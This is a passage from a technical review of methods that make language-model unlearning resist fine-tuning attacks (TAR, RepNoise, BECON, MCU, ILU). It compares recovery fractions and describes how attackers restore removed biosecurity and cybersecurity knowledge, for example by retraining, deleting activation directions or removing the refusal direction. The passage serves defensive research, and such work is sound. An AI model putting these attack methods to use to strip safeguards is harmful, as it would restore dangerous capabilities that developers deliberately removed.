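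A lack of knowledge can't fully explain why DETER outlasts filtering. A model with no knowledge of a subject already has to learn it from scratch, and removing knowledge can't make that any harder. If another model with the same architecture takes longer to learn the subject, something in its weights must be slowing it down.

The filtered model still knows some medicine. The filter caught 99% of the medical documents in a labelled test, but some medicine remains in other texts. DETER may counteract what the model learns from these texts, so part of its advantage could come from knowing less medicine. However, token-level filtering removes much of this leftover material, and at one billion parameters it only doubled the number of tokens needed, while DETER multiplied it by 20. Token-level filtering also damaged answers about biology more than DETER did, so a general loss of nearby knowledge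 is unlikely to explain DETER's lead.

Suppression worked far better during pretraining than after it. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to the same medical documents after pretraining, with a penalty to protect the model's other predictions. At 521 million parameters, this raised resistance to only 1.06 times that of filtering. Starting DETER 60% of the way through pretraining raised it to 16 times that of filtering, slightly more than starting at the beginning, though the model's performance in biology fell more. Ascent seems to produce lasting resistance only when ordinary pretraining continues alongside it. Perhaps the network then builds its other abilities on weights that are a poor starting point for learning medicine, but Glarou and Jaggi have not examined the representations to check.

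An obstacle of this kind may be less dependable than a lack of knowledge, because an attacker might get round it without teaching the model the missing facts. Defences trained against simulated attacks carry the same risk. Glarou and Jaggi varied the learning rate, the warm-up and the optimiser in their attacks, but they always trained the model directly on PubMed. An attacker could first fine-tune the model on unrelated text, or shrink its weights slightly, as Lee and colleagues did to break RepNoise. If such a step eliminated DETER's lead over filtering, that would suggest the lead came from an obstacle that is easy to remove.

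## Adversarial meta-learning against fine-tuning attacks

DETER trains a network to predict medical text badly. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) trains a finished model to do badly on dangerous text even after someone has fine-tuned it on such text. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks during training and adjusted the model's weights so that the attacks would fail.

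TAR is a form of meta-learning, which chooses a model's starting weights according to what happens when training continues from them. Researchers normally use it to find weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but TAR uses it to find weights that make one particular subject hard to learn.

### Training against simulated attacks

The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, which doesn't have to be tamper-resistant. Tamirisa and colleagues used Random Mapping, which resembles RMU but gives each token its own random vector and turns the token's activations towards that vector at every layer.

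The second stage repeats four steps 750 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along the way, test the copy on other forget text and compute the gradient that would make it do worse.
3. Compute a gradient on retain text that preserves the original model's other abilities.
4. Discard the copy and apply both gradients to the original model.

Formally, TAR minimises

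λ_TR · E_attack[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and E_attack for the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked copy does badly on forget text. The two λs set the balance between resistance and general ability. The retain loss is

L_retain(θ) = E_x[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖² ].

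Here x is retain text, L_LM is the next-token prediction loss, and h_θ(x) and h₀(x) are the hidden states of the model being trained and the starting model. The second term keeps the model's hidden states on harmless text close to their original values.

Applying the copy's gradient to the original model is an approximation. Let θ′ = attack(θ), and let J be the matrix of derivatives of θ′ with respect to θ. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is Jᵀ∇L_TR(θ′). For an attack of one plain gradient step with learning rate α, J equals I − αH, where I is the identity matrix and H holds the second derivatives of the attacker's loss. For an attack of 64 steps, J is a product of 64 such matrices, which takes far too much computation for a model with eight billion weights. TAR uses a straight-through estimate, which replaces J with I. If a simulated attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 1.4, and the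 gradient of L_TR at 1.4 is 0.5, TAR applies that 0.5 to the original weight of 2.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight becomes 1.95. The estimate ignores how changing the original weights changes the attack's updates, so only experiments can show whether the result resists real attacks.

### Why entropy worked better than cross-entropy

An obvious choice for L_TR is the attacker's own cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss jumped at the start of each simulated attack but soon fell again, so the attacker recovered quickly. They got much better results by maximising the attacked copy's entropy, as MaxEnt does for an unattacked model. This means minimising

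L_TR = Σ_v p(v|x) log p(v|x),

where v runs over every possible next token. By the end of training, the simulated attacker failed along the whole 64-step path.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, which probably explains part of the difference. Suppose the developer tests the copy at four points in an attack. Losses of 100, 2, 2 and 2 average 26.5, but a steady loss of 11 would be much better at stopping the attacker. With Llama 3's vocabulary, entropy can't exceed ln 128,256, or 11.76, so a high average requires high entropy throughout the attack. But Tamirisa and colleagues capped the cross-entropy in their comparison, and the loss still fell soon after the start, so the missing limit can't be the whole explanation. The case for entropy is based on these loss curves rather than on a proof.

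Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps, then ran a real attack of 1,000 steps on each model. Longer simulated attacks gave longer protection, as measured by how long the attacker's loss stayed high.

### The recovery fractions

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured accuracy on WMDP before and after 500-step fine-tuning attacks. They averaged the results over 24 attacks for chemistry and 26 for biosecurity, varying the data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Retain accuracy is accuracy on MMLU, excluding the subjects closest to the forgotten one. The figures below come from a revised version of the 2024 paper, which averages three runs of each attack with different random seeds.

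| Subject | Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy, clean | Forget accuracy, after attack | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | | |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% | −0.07 |
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | | |
| Biosecurity | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 0.86 |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 0.17 |

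For chemistry, the recovery fraction for RMU is (46.0 − 27.5)/(47.8 − 27.5), or 0.91. For TAR it is (27.1 − 28.4)/(47.8 − 28.4), or −0.07, which is negative because accuracy fell slightly during the attacks. The two models' forget scores were less than a point apart before the attacks, yet the attacks restored nearly all of RMU's lost accuracy and none of TAR's.

The 0.91 figure may be an underestimate of RMU's recovery. Another method in the comparison did not lower chemistry accuracy, which stayed at 50.0%, but the same attacks then reduced it to 45.7%. The attacks therefore seem to lower accuracy slightly themselves, and 46.0% may be about the highest accuracy any model could reach after them.

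However, the chemistry models are not a matched pair, because their retain accuracies differ by 11.1 points. The undefended model's retain accuracy is 43.2 points above chance. TAR lost 11.7 of those points, more than a quarter, while RMU lost 0.6. The biosecurity models have the same gap in retain accuracy, and their clean forget scores also differ by three points. As with UNDO on Gemma, general damage might explain some of the resistance, so the table alone doesn't show that TAR protects the forgotten subject in particular.

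Two other models from the same study make a better comparison, though Tamirisa and colleagues don't pair them. One had only the first stage, Random Mapping. The other had both stages, with λ_TR reduced from 4 to 1. Both had to forget biosecurity:

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy, clean | Forget accuracy, after attack | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Mapping alone | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 0.79 |
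| TAR with λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% | 0.26 |

These models differ by only two points on the forget score and three on utility, and the more resistant model has the higher utility. General damage, at least as MMLU measures it, therefore can't explain why that model recovered less. The difference in recovery must come from the second stage of training, though it could still depend on the kind of attack.

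### The dispute over durability

The first version of the TAR paper reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) retested the released models and found that resistance varied greatly with evaluation details. The retest ran three of the original biosecurity attacks five times each with the TAR developers' own code, changing only the random order of the training examples. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, but the most successful run of each attack reached more than 60% accuracy, not far from the undefended model's accuracy. Small changes to the training software and procedure also affected the outcome, and some made recovery more consistent.

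The first released model also revealed knowledge without any fine-tuning. It scored near chance with the standard WMDP prompt but above 45% when Qi and colleagues changed the prompt's format and read the answers from its full responses. Fine-tuning tests miss this kind of weakness. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues more broadly that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since users can manipulate prompts or internal representations with much less effort.

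Tamirisa and colleagues found two faults in their original work and revised the paper. They attributed the prompt weakness to a significant amount of forget material in their retain set. After they cleaned the data and trained new models, the weakness disappeared. Qi and colleagues confirmed this but found that the new biosecurity model had become too sensitive to harmless questions about biology.

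The other fault was that the software supplying the training examples ignored the random seeds chosen for each run. As a result, the test attacks presented examples only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. After this was fixed, the loss still stayed on a high plateau for about 500 steps in nearly all attacks. Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the outcome varied with the order of the examples.

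The recovery fractions above already include these revisions, so the two groups disagree less than it might seem. TAR slowed most of the tested attacks for 500 steps but was not reliable for 1,000.

The averages also make it hard to see which attacks worked. Both groups found one type of attack that largely broke TAR, but it made up only 2 of the 28 attacks in the original biosecurity evaluation. In an invented example, if 22 attacks left accuracy at 30% and four raised it to 64%, the average would be 35.2%, the same as TAR's biosecurity result. The average may matter to an ordinary user who fine-tunes the model without meaning to restore the unlearned knowledge, but not to an attacker, who can keep the best run.

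### RepNoise and the luck of one run

RepNoise trains a model, without simulating attacks, so that its representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise at every layer. This is meant to remove the harmful information so that fine-tuning can't easily recover it. Experimenters test this by measuring how often the model gives harmful answers after an attack.

*Representation Noising* (2024) reports that applying RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-chat barely changed its general ability, with MMLU falling from 46% to 45%, and made it neither more nor less safe before an attack. The original and defended models therefore match closely if refusal replaces the forget score, and any benefit of RepNoise should appear only after fine-tuning.

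That benefit depends heavily on chance. When Qi and colleagues repeated the original attacks in random order, the worst of five runs at two of the three learning rates left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, found similar variation when they compared RepNoise with BECON, their own method. The harmful score here is the percentage of answers to malicious questions that a moderation model flags as harmful:

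| Attack | Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More passes through the data | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| More passes through the data | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

RepNoise looks clearly better against both attacks if only the first seed is run. Across all three seeds, BECON has a lower mean against one attack and the methods are about equal against the other. The spread is the more useful difference, since BECON's results stay within three points while RepNoise's range over more than 28.

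### Slopes, curvature and plateaus

BECON comes from a mathematical account of how a model's weights can slow down an attack. Fine-tuning follows the slope of the attacker's loss downhill, so its speed depends on the shape of the loss around the released weights. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves in each direction. Its condition number is

κ = σ_max / σ_min,

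the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. For a bowl-shaped loss with its minimum at θ*, gradient descent with a suitable fixed learning rate satisfies

‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²,

where θ_t stands for the weights after t steps. When κ is large, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and the bound falls slowly. Earlier researchers therefore tried to protect models by raising κ for the harmful task.

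Nguyen and colleagues point out that this is only an upper bound, so the actual descent may be much faster. In an invented example with two weights, the loss L = ½(100x² + y²) has a κ of 100. Starting from x = 1 and y = 1, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 takes x to 0 and y to 0.99, which cuts the loss by about 99%, from 50.5 to 0.49. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, where the gradient is small, each step cuts the loss by only about 2%. Slow descent here requires a small gradient as well as a large κ.

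BECON therefore places the model on a plateau of the harmful loss, a region where the loss is high but nearly flat. Let L_H be the harmful loss and g its gradient at θ. The method takes a trial step of length ρ in the attacker's direction, to θ − ρg/‖g‖, and penalises the resulting improvement:

L_plateau = L_H(θ) − L_H(θ − ρg/‖g‖) ≈ ρ‖g‖.

The approximation holds for small ρ. With ρ = 0.01, a gradient of length 30 would give the attacker an improvement of about 0.3, while one of length 2 would give only 0.02. The full method puts more weight on the examples most sensitive to the trial step. It also raises an estimate of σ_max and lowers an estimate of σ_min. Both estimates use gradients on small groups of examples because the full Hessian is far too large to compute.

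In an experiment where users mixed harmful examples into a harmless fine-tuning job, models with ordinary safety training had a harmful score of 23.9. Changing the curvature alone reduced it to 20.1, promoting a plateau reduced it to 10.4, and doing both reduced it to 3.7. This supports the idea that small gradients matter more than curvature alone. Booster, an earlier method, also penalises improvement after a small harmful step but has no curvature term. It did about as well as BECON when attackers had full control of the fine-tuning, so adding the curvature terms may make little difference for open-weight models.

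The protection fades as the attack continues. These scores are from attacks on Llama-2-7B with one random seed:

| Passes through the attack data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

All three defences end at nearly the same level, and Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". TAR's poor result is less surprising because the table concerns refusal, on which TAR also did poorly in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests. After attacks, it complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

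BECON scored nearly the same as the original model on MMLU (45.1% versus 45.7%) but lower on a set of easy science questions (71.7% versus 76.3%). An experimenter who checked only MMLU would conclude that the two models had matching utility.

Nguyen and colleagues also added BECON to NPO and tested both versions on unlearning the WMDP biosecurity questions in Zephyr-7B. Both versions started at about 26% accuracy. After an attack with 60 text samples, accuracy rose to 63% with NPO alone and 36% with NPO and BECON. If the original model scores 63.7%, as Zhong and colleagues measured, the recovery fractions are about 0.98 and 0.27. The difference is large, but the attack was tiny compared with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used. The comparison also covers only the forget score, so it doesn't establish that the models match in utility.

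The theory assumes a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent on the full dataset, but a language model's loss has a more complicated shape and attackers normally train on small batches. Popular optimisers such as AdamW also divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so small gradients don't necessarily mean small steps, and an attacker could cross a plateau faster than the theory predicts.

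### Missing knowledge or obstructed training

A filtered model resists fine-tuning because it has to learn the facts for the first time. TAR and BECON may instead resist because their weights are a poor starting point for training, even if the facts are still there. Accuracy after one attack can't distinguish these explanations, but several other observations can.

Training on unrelated text is the most direct test. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models didn't improve on WMDP after fine-tuning on Wikipedia, while models with circuit breaking recovered. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the corrected TAR model on its own retain set, it regained most of its biosecurity accuracy. The retain set came from a collection chosen for its relevance to biology, so it wasn't wholly unrelated. But TAR had already trained on it without restoring that accuracy, so it probably didn't teach the model so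 many missing answers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions.

Failure to recover on this test is weaker evidence. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biosecurity model on economics texts, and its WMDP accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%, while its economics accuracy improved by five points. The retain-set result shows that most of the biosecurity knowledge was still there, although it would have seemed gone from the economics result alone.

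Another experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues shows that TAR can block fine-tuning even when the model still shows knowledge of the forbidden subject. They left out Random Mapping and applied only the second stage. Before any attack, the model still answered 47.3% of the biosecurity questions correctly, so it clearly knew some of the material. After the attacks, its average accuracy was 35.5%, almost the same as with the full method. Missing knowledge can't explain why fine-tuning on the forbidden subject made the model worse at it.

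Retain accuracy supports the same conclusion, because it is also low when TAR keeps the forget score low after an attack. In one attack of 1,000 steps on biology text, the cross-entropy loss never fell below 7, which is about as bad as choosing at random among 1,100 tokens. A model that lacked only biology knowledge would still predict the ordinary English in such text. The attack seems to have damaged the model's general ability to predict language, which kept the forbidden knowledge from showing.

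Qi and colleagues found a likely cause in the first few steps, where the gradients were extremely large and the attacker's loss shot up before falling again. When they made the start of training steadier, the spike largely disappeared and the biosecurity accuracy reliably recovered. The invented loss from earlier can spike in the same way. From x = 1 and y = 1, a learning rate of 0.03 instead of 0.01 takes x to −2 and raises the loss from 50.5 to about 200, because the step overshoots the minimum and lands higher up on the other side. TAR's obstacle is therefore gradients that are too large, almost the opposite of BECON's plateau, where they are too small.

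Resistance that comes from an obstacle is also likely to depend on the type of attack. One type raised the biosecurity score of an early version of TAR to 58.7%, but only to 29.7% after Tamirisa and colleagues added simulated attacks of the same general type to the training. They reasonably present this as evidence that developers can repair weaknesses one at a time, but it also shows how much the protection depends on anticipating the attack. If the knowledge had been missing, the earlier version should have resisted too. The wide variation between RepNoise's random seeds also suggests an obstacle, since reordering the same examples doesn't change what a model can learn from them. But this variation is weaker evidence than recovery on harmless data, because fine-tuning is sometimes unstable in ordinary models.

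An obstacle can still be useful because it may stop users from removing a safeguard by accident and may slow an attacker down. But the attacker needs only a better training procedure to defeat it, whereas restoring missing knowledge also requires text that contains that knowledge. In either case, the first person to succeed can publish the restored weights, so nobody else has to repeat the attack.

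## Unlearned checkpoints that start from nearly equal scores

Ordinary unlearning methods also differ in how well they withstand fine-tuning, even when they start from the same model and reach nearly the same clean scores. Xiao and colleagues attribute this difference to the geometry of a model's activations. They seem to be the only researchers working on unlearning after training who have deliberately matched checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) before comparing their resistance.

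### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues recorded the output of the feed-forward part, or MLP, of each layer in Llama-3.1-8B for every token in the forget set. Principal component analysis describes these vectors using perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, and so on, ordered from largest to smallest variance, where σ_k² is the variance along v_k. The first few directions, the dominant components, account for most of the variance, and the rest are the minor components. Dominant components tend to reflect features that many texts share, such as topic and grammar, while minor components tend to reflect what is peculiar to one text.

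Let h_o, h_u and h_r be the same activation in the original model, the unlearned model and the attacked model. The share of the change along v_k that the attack reverses is

Recovery_k = ⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩.

This ratio describes activations, unlike the recovery fraction R, which describes accuracy. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and the attack often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along minor components. NPO and RMU showed the same pattern.

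A simplified model of training accounts for both findings. If the weights move only a little, each unlearning step shifts an activation roughly in proportion to the gradient of the loss at that activation. For RMU, this gradient is the activation minus an unrelated target, so it varies most where the activations vary most. The squared change along v_k is then roughly proportional to σ_k². The attack follows the same rule in the other direction, which gives

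Recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T),

where T is the number of attack steps and c is a constant. Suppose c·σ_k² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 30 steps the attack has reversed 95% of the change along the dominant component and 3% along the minor one. After 1,000 steps it has reversed 63% along the minor one too, so this formula predicts a delay rather than permanent protection.

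Xiao and colleagues give another reason why minor components should stay changed. The gradients from different examples in a training batch mostly push a dominant component in the same direction, so they add up, but they push a minor component in different directions and largely cancel. The signal-to-noise ratio is about √(Bρ/(1 − ρ)), where B is the batch size and ρ is the share of the variance that texts on the same subject have in common. With a batch of 16, a ρ of 0.9 gives a ratio of 12, and a ρ of 0.01 gives 0.4. This argument applies to an attacker who trains on some facts to recover others, as in Deeb and Roger's split test, but not to one who already has text containing the missing facts.

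### Steering unlearning away from the dominant components

Minor Component Unlearning, or MCU, removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. The strongest version builds on a loss called MLP Breaking,

L = E[ max(0, ⟨h, h_o⟩ / ‖h_o‖²) ],

which pushes each MLP output h towards a right angle with its original value h_o. In an invented case with two directions, let h_o be (10, 1), with the first number along the dominant component. The loss starts at 1. Setting the 10 to zero reduces it to 1/101, or about 0.01, although the minor component hasn't changed at all. MCU deletes the dominant component from both vectors, so the loss stays at 1 until training changes the minor one.

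MCU removes the average activation and the leading principal components, 32 directions in total for cybersecurity and 8 for biosecurity. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking reduced accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after the attack only from 55.8% to 52.0%. Adding CIR instead, which filters widely shared directions out of each weight update, reduced it to 37.2%, and adding both reduced it to 31.6%. So the geometry may well explain part of the fragility, but changing the loss alone hardly helps. This may be partly because MCU controls which activations the loss penalises, but the resulting weight update can still affect dominant components.

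### The matched comparison

These versions had different forget scores before the attack, so they weren't matched pairs. To get closer matches, Xiao and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every pass through the data, attacked all of them, and compared checkpoints with nearly the same forget accuracy. Both methods used MLP Breaking and CIR:

| Subject | MCU added? | Unlearning steps | Forget accuracy, clean | Forget accuracy, after attack | R |
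|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | No | 96 | 23.6% | 38.9% | 0.45 |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | 208 | 23.9% | 32.6% | 0.26 |
| Biosecurity | No | 154 | 23.2% | 29.6% | 0.16 |
| Biosecurity | Yes | 231 | 22.8% | 25.4% | 0.06 |

All four checkpoints also had losses on Wikipedia text within 0.1% of the original model's. The comparison doesn't include MMLU, but an experiment on another model, Qwen3-8B, does. Its cybersecurity score was 28.0% without MCU and 29.0% with it, and its MMLU score was 75.7% without MCU and 75.8% with it. After the attack, the forget score was 41.7% without MCU and 36.4% with it.

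MCU took more steps to reach the same forget score, but longer unlearning is unlikely to explain its advantage. A checkpoint unlearned without MCU had a slightly higher Wikipedia loss, so its run was probably longer. Its clean cybersecurity score was 20.2%, but it still reached 37.2% after the attack. Similarly, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* describes a case in which the probability of generating harmful answers kept falling after accuracy had reached chance, but the unlearning was still not robust.

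The small size of the test is a more serious problem. Xiao and colleagues define accuracy as the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and they test on about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biosecurity questions. Raising that probability from 0 to 1 on two or three questions would produce the 6.3-point gap in cybersecurity, and doing so on little more than one question would produce the 4.2-point gap in biosecurity. Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of removed directions partly by how well the model resisted the attack. This hardly matters for cybersecurity, where every number from 2 to 32 gave a similar result. But for biosecurity, removing only 2 directions left the model at 36.7% after the attack, worse than the 29.7% without MCU.

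An attack that targeted the activations gave similar results. The attacker fine-tuned the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's MLP outputs on the training facts, then tested it on the other facts. Cybersecurity accuracy rose from 19.1% to 35.8% without MCU, and from 25.8% to 28.7% with it. This is a diagnostic test rather than a realistic threat, because anyone who has the original model has no need to attack the unlearned one.

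### Larger gaps between closely matched models

The full results for cybersecurity contain a larger gap between models that also match on MMLU, though Xiao and colleagues don't point it out. Some of these models were trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each update at nearby weights where the loss is worse. This favours solutions that small weight changes don't disturb.

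| Method | MMLU | Forget accuracy, clean | Forget accuracy, after attack | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU + CIR + SAM | 64.4% | 24.7% | 49.2% | 0.74 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 0.18 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3% | 26.2% | 28.5% | 0.07 |

The three models start within 1.5 points of each other on the forget score and 0.9 on MMLU. The two that use SAM differ mainly in their unlearning loss, yet the attack leaves them more than 20 points apart, a gap too large to attribute to the small sample of 41 questions. MLP Breaking changes the part of the network where researchers think much factual knowledge is stored, which may be why its effect lasts longer. On biosecurity, the same two combinations ended only 1.6 points apart, but their MMLU scores differed by almost eight points, so the models weren't a matched pair.

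The table also weakens the claim that MCU is more reliable than SAM. With the same base method, SAM did three points better here, which is too small a difference to rank them. MCU did better on biosecurity and on a test about the dates of historical events.

### Invariance to harmless fine-tuning

Another addition to ordinary unlearning, called ILU (invariant LLM unlearning), is meant to keep harmless fine-tuning from restoring the knowledge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty to the usual RMU or NPO loss:

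L = L_unlearn + λ · ( ∂ℓ(w·f_θ; D) / ∂w )², evaluated at w = 1.

D is a dataset unrelated to the forget set. The default is GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. f_θ stands for the model's outputs, w is a number that multiplies them, ℓ is the loss on D, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when scaling the outputs slightly up or down wouldn't improve the model's predictions on D. Wang and colleagues reason that fine-tuning will then disturb the model less.

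The penalty is a weak constraint, however. If the outputs are logits z and the correct token is y, the derivative is the average over D of Σ_v p_v·z_v − z_y, where p_v is the probability of token v. A model can bring this average to zero by being neither too confident nor too cautious, even if further training could still teach it a lot about mathematics. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee resistance, so evidence that ILU works has to come from experiments.

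In one of those experiments, Zephyr-7B scored 32% on WMDP biosecurity after RMU, both with and without ILU, and its MMLU accuracy was 57.6% with ILU and 57.5% without it. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on six unrelated tasks, such as sorting news articles and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Averaged over the tasks and three points during fine-tuning, biosecurity accuracy rose to 58% for plain RMU but only 35% with ILU. The original model scored 64%, so R was about 0.81 without ILU and 0.09 with it.

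Training on the forgotten subject undid more of the unlearning. After one pass through 60 samples from the forget set, plain RMU returned to 64%, an R of 1, while the ILU version reached 46%, an R of 0.44. A version with SAM instead of ILU recovered less, rising from 34% to 40%. ILU therefore protects a model much better against accidental recovery than against an attacker with the right data, which fits its design.

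Wang and colleagues also compared the direction in which unlearning moved the weights with the direction of later fine-tuning. For NPO the cosine between the two was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed the weight changes from unlearning. With ILU it was 0.09, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. In a test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO with ILU resisted harmless fine-tuning about as well as TAR, and training took about two hours instead of more than five days.

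### Six checkpoints and school mathematics

An independent test of ILU gave less encouraging results. In a small study posted on a forum in 2026, an experimenter fine-tuned six released checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. One of them, IDK-AP, comes from a method that teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know. The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biosecurity questions:

| Checkpoint | MMLU, clean | WMDP, clean | WMDP, after GSM8K | R |
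|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 62.5% | 28.1% | 69.5% | 0.92 |
| ILU-RMU | 65.3% | 34.0% | 57.8% | 0.61 |
| NPO | 54.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% | 0.48 |
| NPO-ILU | 54.7% | 27.2% | 44.3% | 0.37 |
| IDK-AP | 47.3% | 35.2% | 40.4% | 0.14 |
| GradDiff | 24.9% | 26.4% | 54.1% | 0.59 |

The RMU checkpoint regained nearly all of its lost accuracy after fine-tuning on school mathematics alone, so RMU had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. But GradDiff's MMLU score started at chance and rose by almost 30 points during the same fine-tuning, so its biosecurity score may have risen only because the model regained general ability.

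IDK-AP recovered the least, but its MMLU score was also much lower than RMU's, and fine-tuning reduced that score further to 41.1%. General damage could have limited its recovery. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) proposes a measure to distinguish such a collapse from resistance to tampering.

NPO and NPO-ILU have the closest clean scores, less than half a point apart. Fine-tuning raised their biosecurity accuracy by 22.5 and 17.1 points respectively. The difference favours ILU, but ILU trains on GSM8K by default, so the test may overstate its resistance. Both models also wrote incoherent text. Multiple-choice scoring only compares the probabilities of four answers, so a model's score can rise even if it still can't explain any of them. This pair is therefore weak evidence of a difference in usable knowledge.

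ILU-RMU's 24-point rise is also hard to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose Zephyr version started at 32% and averaged 36% during GSM8K fine-tuning. The base models and fine-tuning settings differ, and the forum study doesn't report repeated runs. Its RMU and ILU-RMU checkpoints also came from different organisations, so ILU may not be the only difference between them.

### A different attack, a different order

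The experimenter also tried to recover the knowledge without training. For each checkpoint, they averaged the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set prompts, then deleted the direction of that average difference from the unlearned model's activations. RMU pushes activations on forget-set text along a fixed direction, so deleting a similar direction should partly undo the unlearning.

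This restored 57% of the lost accuracy for RMU, 61% for ILU-RMU, 64% for NPO and 19% for IDK-AP. RMU had been by far the most fragile under fine-tuning, but here it recovered slightly less than NPO. That difference is too small to show that NPO is more fragile than RMU under this attack, especially since the NPO figure is the best of 16 variants of the attack. NPO and NPO-ILU had been only five points apart after fine-tuning, but here they differed clearly, and the experimenter found no confirmed recovery for NPO-ILU. The difference between two matched checkpoints can therefore depend on whether the attacker changes weights or activations.

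The experimenter also deleted the direction that makes a model refuse requests, in case refusals were hiding the knowledge. Only ILU-RMU allowed a clean test. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to zero, but its biosecurity score didn't improve, which is evidence against that explanation for this checkpoint. We can't use this result to rank the methods because, as *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, an attack that recovers nothing from any method gives no information about their robustness.

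### Reading the recovered answers

The experimenter read a sample of the answers that RMU and ILU-RMU wrote out for questions they got right only after the direction was removed. Only 40% of the sampled RMU answers and 47% of the sampled ILU-RMU answers gave reasoning that supported the correct choice. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the choice, didn't support it or made no sense.

Even among questions that the models answered correctly both before and after the deletion, only 63% and 60% of the answers gave sound reasoning, so the unsound reasoning doesn't mean that more than half of the recovery was false. Unlearning seems to have damaged the models' explanations in general, since the original model contradicted itself only about 7% of the time. The percentages are consistent with samples of 30 answers, which would be too small to distinguish 40% from 47%. A smaller check after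 fine-tuning on GSM8K found a similar pattern, but the experimenter knew which model had written each answer.

### Eight methods under the same attacks

A larger comparison avoids some of these problems. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct themselves and put the results through the same 11 attacks, six of which alter weights or activations. They chose the checkpoint from each method with the best balance of forgetting and general ability. They also scored written answers with MT-Bench, a test that picks up incoherent text. The original model scored 0.78 on it and 70% on the WMDP biosecurity questions. Five of the methods fall into groups with close clean scores:

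| Method | MMLU | MT-Bench (0 to 1) | WMDP, clean | WMDP, after the strongest tampering attack | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 59% | 0.68 | 26% | 57% | 0.70 |
| ELM | 59% | 0.76 | 24% | 71% | 1.02 |
| Circuit breaking | 61% | 0.76 | 26% | 66% | 0.91 |
| GradDiff | 52% | 0.13 | 25% | 67% | 0.93 |
| TAR | 54% | 0.12 | 28% | 36% | 0.19 |

ELM trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. It had the same MMLU score as RMU and a slightly lower forget score, but after tampering its forget score was 14 points higher. Circuit breaking started with the same forget score as RMU and was nine points higher after tampering. RMU's written answers were somewhat worse than those of the other two, so slight general damage might have helped it resist tampering.

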